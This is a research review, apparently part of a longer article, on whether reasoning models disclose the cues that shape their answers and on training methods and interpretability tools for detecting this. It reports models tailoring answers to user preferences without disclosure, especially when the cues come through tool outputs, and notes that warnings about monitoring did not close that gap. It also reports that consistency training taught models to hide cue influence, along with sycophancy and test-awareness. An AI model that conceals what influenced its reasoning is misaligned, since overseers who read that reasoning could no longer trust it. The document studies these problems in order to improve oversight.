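Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 models, including newer ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Each model received a user's request about a contested issue, along with a cue to the user's preferences, such as their political views. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as emails an agent had retrieved.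 The preference was either stated or had to be inferred. Gema and colleagues counted the cue's influence as disclosed only if the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

All 15 models disclosed less often when the cue came from a tool than when it was in the user's message, with a gap ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. They also disclosed less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning did not reliably close the gap in undisclosed tailoring. The lower disclosure of tool cues is a problem for anyone who supervises agents by reading their reasoning, because agents get much of their information from tools.

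Some answers counted as undisclosed tailoring may have matched the preference by coincidence. Every scenario appeared with each of two opposing preferences, so a model that ignored the cue and always took the same side would match the preference half the time. The answers matched in 43% to 58% of cases, depending on the type of cue. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by using only scenarios in which the model took no firm position without the cue, but a model can still lean towards one side by chance on a second run.

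Both Young and Gema and colleagues tested only open-weight models, so their rates may not apply to the leading commercial ones.

### Training a model to ignore the cue

A developer can try to stop a cue, such as a professor's opinion, from influencing the answer, or try to make the model admit the influence. A model can improve at one without improving at the other. It may openly admit following the professor's opinion, or it may learn to follow that opinion less often but stop mentioning it when it does.

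One way to reach the first goal is consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way with and without a cue. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) applied it to GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. The model first answered each question without a cue. The researchers then added a cue pointing to a randomly chosen option and trained the model to reproduce its original reasoning and answer, so nobody had to supply the correct answers.

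The training cue was a user's suggestion that a particular answer might be right. Before training, this cue made the model choose the suggested wrong answer 23 percentage points more often. After training, the effect was 3 points, a reduction of 86%. Across eight kinds of bias that were not in the training data, the average effect fell from 43 to 27 points. Training the model on its own answers to uncued questions also lowered this average, to 38 points, so part of the improvement came from the extra training rather than the paired prompts.

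In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) added a version of consistency training that matches the model's activations instead of its words. The two versions were about equally effective at reducing how often models followed users' wrong suggestions, including in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Training a model to copy its uncued response penalises it for mentioning the cue, even when the cue still influences it, because the uncued response never mentions the cue. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B with Chua and colleagues' method. Both models then followed the training cue less often, but when they did follow it they were much less likely to say so, which made the remaining influence harder to detect.

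Their alternative, rate matching, rewards only the choice of answer. Suppose a model picks the cued option in 40% of responses with the cue and 5% without it. Each response to the cued question then earns

reward = −(0.40 − 0.05) × (T − 0.40)

where T is 1 if the response picks the cued option and 0 if it doesn't. Following the cue earns −0.21 and not following it earns +0.14. The reasoning doesn't enter the formula, so the model is free to mention the cue. Rate matching reduced the influence of cues outside the training data at least as much as the older method did, and it largely preserved disclosure. The exception was GPT-OSS 20B, which disclosed the training cue less often than before.

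Consistency training also assumes that the model behaves well without the cue. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied it to models that were already sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user, and the training made them more sycophantic.

### Does it also teach the model to ignore good advice?

A model that has learned to ignore hints may also ignore correct ones. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four consistency-training methods on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took questions that a model got wrong without a hint and added a hint for either the correct option or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint on more than half of these questions. Training greatly reduced both rates, and for every method the two reductions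 differed by at most 7 percentage points.

The models had not learned a general rule about cues either. Training always placed the cue before the question. When the cue came at the end of the prompt instead, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the harmful influence on both models.

Losing the correct cues may not have been a fault. "I believe the answer is B" reads the same whether B is right or wrong, so the model can tell the two cases apart only from what it knows about the question, and here it had already got the question wrong. A model that gives little weight to unsupported claims should give little weight to correct and incorrect cues alike. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue on similar grounds that one should judge a change of answer by the evidence available at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct.

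A better test therefore varies the quality of the source. Shapira and colleagues gave models a suggestion attributed either to the user or to a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. On half the questions, the model had been right and the suggestion was wrong, and on the rest it was the reverse. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the users' suggestions and 27% of the trustworthy sources', while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%, respectively. A test that used only users' wrong suggestions would favour Opus 5, but Opus 5 also ignored most of the advice from sources it had reason to trust.

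Instructions to resist users' suggestions lowered both rates, and the two reductions were strongly correlated (0.87 among the commercial models). These instructions were prompts, so the result doesn't show what consistency training would do to such models. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) examined training methods and often found the same trade-off between resisting unsupported pressure and accepting real evidence. Similarly, when GPT-5 reasoned for longer, it rejected more of clinicians' wrong suggestions but also more of their correct ones.

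A developer could instead reward correct answers on a mix of cases where the cue is right and cases where it is wrong. Gupta and colleagues cite a study from early 2026 that did this with cues that were right half the time, and its models kept their performance when the cue was correct. Unlike consistency training, this method requires knowing the right answers.

### Training a model to admit the influence

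Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, pursue the second goal. Their method leaves open whether the model should defer to a Stanford professor, and rewards reasoning that lets a reader predict what the model would have answered otherwise. This is counterfactual simulatability, now used as a training signal. The method has five steps:

1. Make pairs of inputs. One version of a question contains a cue and the other does not. Every question has only two options, so a model that changes its answer must move towards the cue or away from it.
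2. Run the model on both versions and record its reasoning and answers.
3. Give a second model, the simulator, the cued question with the first model's reasoning and answer, and ask it to predict the answer without the cue. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right. The simulator also predicts without seeing the reasoning, which shows whether the reasoning helped or misled it.
4. Have the first model rewrite its unfaithful reasoning to state that the cue influenced it. The simulator checks each rewrite, and the model gets up to ten attempts.
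5. Train the model to produce the faithful reasoning and avoid the unfaithful reasoning. Then repeat steps 2 to 5, for up to six rounds.

The fifth step minimises this quantity for each question x:

L = −R log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x) + ε)

Here r⁺ and y⁺ are a faithful chain of thought and its answer, r⁻ and y⁻ are an unfaithful pair, and p is the probability that the model produces them. R weights each example by whether its reasoning helped or misled the simulator, and ε is a tiny number that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If R is 1, the faithful text has a probability of 0.1 and the unfaithful text has a probability of 0.5, then L is 2.58, ignoring ε and using natural logarithms. If training reverses the two probabilities, L falls to 0.74. Real passages have far lower probabilities than these. The training data also include the model's answers to uncued questions,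 to keep those answers stable.

In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving, and the prompt adds that the user thinks it wasn't. Before training, GPT-OSS 120B agreed with the user and argued that the offence was minor. After training, it reasoned that eating the doughnut would typically be judged unacceptable, said that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and again answered that it wasn't wrong. The model was as sycophantic as before, but readers could now see this in its reasoning. Hase and Potts write that the earlier reasoning did not mention the user's opinion, but the published text does mention it, without any sign that it affected the answer.

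### Measuring the improvement with G-mean

Accuracy is a poor measure of whether a reader can detect a cue's influence, because most answers aren't influenced. If a cue changes 16% of answers, a monitor that never reports any influence is right 84% of the time. Hase and Potts therefore use the geometric mean, or G-mean, of two rates:

G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the monitor identifies, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identifies as uninfluenced. With a recall of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.98, the G-mean is √(0.25 × 0.98), or about 0.49. A monitor that never reports an influence has a recall of 0, so its G-mean is also 0. A model can't raise the score by attributing every answer to the cue, because specificity would fall sharply.

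Training raised the G-mean for cues by about 35 points on a 100-point scale, and by 31 to 48 points on the four main datasets. On a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Predictions made without the reasoning barely improved, so the gain came from what the model wrote, not from a change in its answers. The gain also extended to persuasive cues that were not in the training data. Describing the test to the model in the prompt helped much less.

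Hase and Potts also trained models on more general variations, such as asking about a different entity or replacing "most" with "least". On these, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets even that gain came from the answers becoming easier to predict, not from better reasoning. A plausible reason is that a model can usually disclose a cue by adding one sentence, whereas predicting its answer to a related question may require an account of everything it considered. Training on either cues or general variations did not improve performance on the other.

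Another limit appeared with dissuading cues, which argue against an option, for example by marking it as incorrect in a fake programming comment. For Qwen3 235B, training raised the G-mean from 34% to 72% on persuading cues but only from 53% to 57% on dissuading ones. When there are just two options, evidence against A is evidence for B, so the two kinds of cue carry much the same information. The failure suggests that the model learned to report influences only when they were expressed in a familiar form. Hase and Potts note that language models have a history of trouble with negation, which may also have affected the simulator.

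### What an unmentioned cue shows

Hase and Potts concede that their cues are "somewhat artificial". Few people put a leaked answer key in a question, and a model that learns to admit using one may still not mention the influences that matter in practice, such as an applicant's fluency in Spanish. But users often state their own opinions, and unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted cues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents cases in which models reached answers through plainly illogical steps and presented those steps as sound. When asked in a separate conversation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged an illogical step in all 13 of its confirmed cases. This is weak evidence that the model had known about the errors, because it also flagged an illogical step in 40 of the other 56 questions.

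Leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. If a student looks at the answer key and then works out a valid proof, the proof contains nothing false even if it doesn't mention the key. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If a correct hint leads a model to an argument that it can check, the argument supports the answer whether or not the model mentions the hint.

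When the hint is wrong, however, the reasoning can look just as good. In one of Chua and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 first argued that oil spills reduce the nutrients available to plants. When given a cue for the opposite answer, it argued that the oil breaks down and increases them. Someone who saw only the second response would have no reason to suspect that the model had fitted its argument to the cue. Chua and colleagues found that 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses on one set of exam questions contained biased but coherent reasoning, and that consistency training cut this to 15.1%.

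How much an omission matters also depends on whether the model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into chains of thought to test whether the model carries them forward, and finds that the role of the reasoning depends on how hard the task is. A model may settle on the cued option before writing anything if the question is easy, but may need the intermediate steps if it is hard. In that case, a reader can learn something from the steps even if the model never mentions the cue.

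## Explaining surprising answers by editing the prompt

A tester who plants a hint knows which part of the prompt might change the answer. But when a model makes an odd mistake in an ordinary conversation, the cause could be anything in the prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated the search for the cause in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for surprising answers and has an AI agent edit the prompt to find out what produces them.

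### Why Gemma misread a function

In one conversation, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a 50-line animation script. The script contained a function that picks a random whole number:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(r × max) + min

Here r is a random number from 0 up to but not including 1, and floor rounds down. If max is 10 and min is 2, the floor term is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the function returns 2 to 11. Gemma's answer was 2 to 9. This kind of mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses, and most of those worked through each step of the calculation correctly first.

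When the agent renamed max and min to a and b, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The names don't affect what the function returns, so Gemma's description shouldn't depend on them. The agent also tried eight other edits.

| Edit | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| max and min renamed a and b | 3% |
| Only min renamed, to offset | 7% |
| max and min renamed multiplier and offset | 10% |
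| Only max renamed, to a | 17% |
| max and min renamed range and offset | 20% |
| Request to find bugs added | 43% |
| max and min renamed upper and lower | 57% |
| Comment added to explain what each parameter does | 73% |
| Rest of the script removed | 93% |

The words "max" and "min" together suggest the limits of a range, and Gemma seems to have relied on that suggestion instead of its own arithmetic, much as other models gave a riddle's famous answer even though the riddle had been altered. A general reaction to edited text can't explain the result, because the mistake persisted when the rest of the script was removed, which changed far more text than renaming two parameters.

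The agent's written explanations are less reliable than its measurements. For example, the agent rejected the idea that Gemma was avoiding pointing out a bug, even though asking Gemma to find bugs halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of these explanations to be partly wrong, so they score predictions only against the measured effects of edits.

### From a conversation to a testable claim

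CHIVE has four steps:

1. Sample. The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations between users and chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Screen. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and rates how unexpected the behaviour is on a five-point scale. It keeps behaviours that score at least 3 and occur in at least 30% of responses. For each one, it writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response.
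3. Investigate. An agent proposes causes and tests them with about 10 to 15 edits. The target model answers each edited prompt 30 times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 applies the same yes-or-no question to every response.
4. Verify. A judge model scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the explanation. An investigation needs an average of at least 8 to enter the evaluation data.

Each investigation yields up to four claims that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 points and false if it moved the rate by at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues discard anything in between. By this rule, renaming min alone changed Gemma's behaviour and adding the comment did not, while the effect of the request to find bugs fell between the two thresholds.

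Requiring a gap of 50 points makes it unlikely that sampling noise will be mistaken for an effect of the edit. If a behaviour occurs half the time both before and after an edit, two batches of 30 responses will differ by 13 points or more about a third of the time, but almost never by 50. The requirement also means that CHIVE can't use some real effects. For example, an edit that eliminates a behaviour with a rate of 40% doesn't reach the threshold.

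Language models then filter the claims. They remove those based on edits that changed several things at once. They also remove those about behaviours without a definite cause, such as a story's main character changing from Sarah to Anna after trivial edits. Another agent repeats each edit from a short description, such as "change the athlete to a musician", and about 90% of the effects recur. This reduces the risk that a claim depends on one wording, although it doesn't compare the edit with a paraphrase of matching size. For Gemma, filtering and balancing the true and false claims left 1,294 of 4,433.

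Each investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the Claude models when it produces evaluation data, and about $0.90 when it produces training data, which uses fewer edits and only 10 responses per prompt. The training data for one target model, Qwen3-8B, took 28,330 investigations and cost roughly $26,000. These figures exclude the cost of running the target model.

### Three tools that read activations

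Karvonen and colleagues first used the claims to test tools that translate a model's activations into words. Claude Opus 4.8 acted as the predictor. It read a conversation and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true, either from the transcript alone or with up to five queries to one of three tools:

- An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples. One of its training tasks was to guess the text just before or after the point that the activations came from.
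- A natural-language autoencoder consists of two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained the two together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original.
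- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a few features from a large learned set, much like the preeclampsia features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each feature has a short label written by a language model.

The table shows the results for Gemma, including repeats with two other predictors. The score, called AUROC, is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

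| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools didn't help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, either. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

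### Naming the cause and the effect but not the link

The tools' output almost always described both the concept the edit targeted and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included a statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Even a search of its descriptions for every token found such a statement for only 1.2% of claims, so looking in the wrong places doesn't explain the low rate. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of the true claims, but also for 30% of the false ones, and they added almost nothing to what the predictor could infer from the transcript.

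A likely reason is that an activation reflects what the model represents at one point in a single run, whereas a causal claim is about what would happen in a different run. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether finding the link requires analysing the model's weights, or whether the activations contain it and current tools fail to detect it.

In one case, a description from the natural-language autoencoder misled the predictor. A user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder described famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the autoencoder, the predictor had identified that setting as the only place the name appeared and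 had leaned towards the right answer.

The same kinds of tool had done better on models with implanted quirks. *Activation Oracles* tested models trained to play a version of the game Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The word appears nowhere in the conversation, so it stands out if a tool detects it in the activations. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads a model's internals. In an ordinary conversation, the cause of an answer is usually in the prompt among many other details, so naming it helps the predictor little.

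Natural-language autoencoders also invent details, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a more extreme case, in which an autoencoder whose training started from implausible descriptions rebuilt activations nearly as accurately as usual, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Accurate rebuilding therefore doesn't guarantee a true description.

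These results don't show that examining a model's internals is useless. The tools could only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out interventions, such as suppressing a feature, because these would come close to running the experiment being predicted. The target models were also fairly small, with 8 and 27 billion parameters, and the filters favoured behaviours with a clear cause that a prompt edit can reveal.

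Nobody needs the tools in such cases, since anyone can edit the prompt and rerun it. The tools would be more useful where no clean edit exists, such as finding out whether an agent privately suspected that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues see failure on the easier cases as a bad sign for the harder ones. But the tools may do better at detecting an unspoken suspicion because, like the Taboo word, it doesn't appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions mentioned suspicion of a test more often in test transcripts than in real use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic.

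### Training a model to predict the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's claims to train models to predict their own behaviour. After a model had given its surprising answer, they asked it whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed the behaviour, and trained it to reply with the measured result, Yes or No. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such questions and Qwen3.5 397B on about 40,000. The larger model had carried out its own investigations, so it wasn't simply learning from a more capable model.

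Training made both models much better at predicting the effects of edits in new investigations, including some based on a different kind of conversation. Their scores were within 0.03 of those of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts without special training, so they did about as well as a strong outside observer but not clearly better.

The model also improved on cue tests, which were not part of the training. In these tests, the model had to say whether its answer would change if a cue were removed. The model's answer agreed with the cue in every test case, but the cue had changed the answer in only half of them.

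| Model and cue | Influenced answers recognised, before and after training | False alarms, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100% and 82% | 100% and 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, hints in exam questions | 99% and 83% | 99% and 53% |
| Qwen3.5 397B, user's opinion | 0% and 11% | 0% and 0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B, hints in exam questions | 19% and 45% | 1% and 1% |

Before training, the small model almost always attributed its answers to the cue, while the large model almost never did. Training made both better at telling when the cue had changed their answers, but the large model still missed 89% of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed its answer.

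Training on the agent's open-ended explanations gave mixed results. When asked why it had given an answer, the larger model correctly judged whether the cue was responsible in 68% of cases, up from 59%, while the smaller one didn't improve. In the new investigations, the trained models' explanations helped weaker AI predictors but misled stronger ones, because the explanations confidently named specific edits that often turned out not to matter. The untrained models' explanations gave no benefit. Mayne and colleagues did find gains, perhaps because their models explained decisions about short, structured records rather than odd mistakes in long conversations.

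More capable models also misjudge how simple edits to their prompts will affect their answers. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, added a misleading statement to a maths problem whose answer was 623. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in 9 of 10 attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all 10, though both had predicted that their answer would stay the same. The researchers also trained three smaller models on questions about their own behaviour, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. All three improved on average, on a score that gave no credit for always predicting the more common outcome.

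### Can an outsider learn to predict the model just as well?

A model might learn to predict itself from examples of its past behaviour, as an outsider would, or it might also have access to information about itself that an outsider lacks. *Looking Inward* (2024) tests for this access by cross-training, a more direct method than swapping explanations between models. Researchers train two models on records of the first model's behaviour. If the first model then predicts its own behaviour better than the second model predicts it, the first may be using information that the records don't contain.

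Karvonen and colleagues found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 claims about Qwen, then both on the same number of claims about Llama. Each model predicted the other's behaviour about as well as the other predicted its own.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) had tested the same two models and found that Qwen was much better than Llama at predicting Qwen's answers. They added hints such as "Hint: A" to exam questions and trained each model to say how Qwen's answer would change without the hint. Qwen was exactly right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%.

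Similarity between models may account for some of this advantage. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model can predict itself better than it predicts another model without any introspection, because the two were trained differently. Li and colleagues found a result that fits this view when they trained models to describe Llama 3.1 8B's internal features. Its close relative Llama 3 8B did as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself (77.0 and 76.2 out of 100), while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Zeng and colleagues also found that Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, though one of their other pairs showed a self-prediction advantage.

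In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that is harder to attribute to similarity. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if a cue were removed, using labels that recorded its behaviour before the training. The model's answers drifted somewhat during training, despite a penalty that kept them close to the original ones. Where the old labels and the new behaviour disagreed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. No label described the new behaviour, so an outsider could not have learned about it from the training data.

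The effect persisted even when all the exam-hint labels came from Llama, whose labels matched Qwen's in only 53% of cases. Qwen's explanations matched its own behaviour better than Llama's, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. But when the researchers removed the penalty and let the answers drift further, the explanations matched the old labels better than the new behaviour.

Guo and colleagues also copied activations from one prompt into another. Copies that changed the model's answer tended to change its explanation in the same direction (correlation 0.89). This suggests that the model explains its answer using some of the same computation that produces the answer. Such reuse would count as privileged access in the sense of the cross-training test, but it doesn't require the model to be aware of its own reasoning. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026)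 interprets the earlier self-prediction results in a similar way.

The models' behaviour drifted during training in these experiments, which makes it harder to claim that training improves self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) notes that training a model to predict its own behaviour also changes that behaviour, so testing it against the original labels can overstate its self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues tried to prevent this drift in one version of Qwen3-8B by penalising changes in its ordinary responses. Its behaviour stayed almost the same, but its predictions didn't improve.

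The largest reported advantage comes from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which used CHIVE's method to produce some of its training data. The researchers gave Qwen3.6 27B a separate "observer" role, in which it answers questions about its own conduct, such as whether it lied or flattered the user. The observer had an average AUROC of 0.907, while two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647. But another outside model without that training scored 0.828 just by reading the transcripts. The two larger models may have scored poorly partly because the training didn't suit them, so the gap probably exaggerates the value of access to the model's internals.

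Karvonen and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differs from Li and colleagues'. Privileged access may be fragile, or it may appear only after a model has learned the general patterns in its behaviour, which takes more data when the edits are as varied as CHIVE's. Answer length could also matter. Li and colleagues asked about a one-letter answer, which a model can work out again while reading the question. Gemma made its mistake about randomNum at the end of a long explanation, which a model can't write again if it must reply Yes or No at once. Cross-training the same two models on short and long answers, with equally varied edits and equal amounts of data, would test this.
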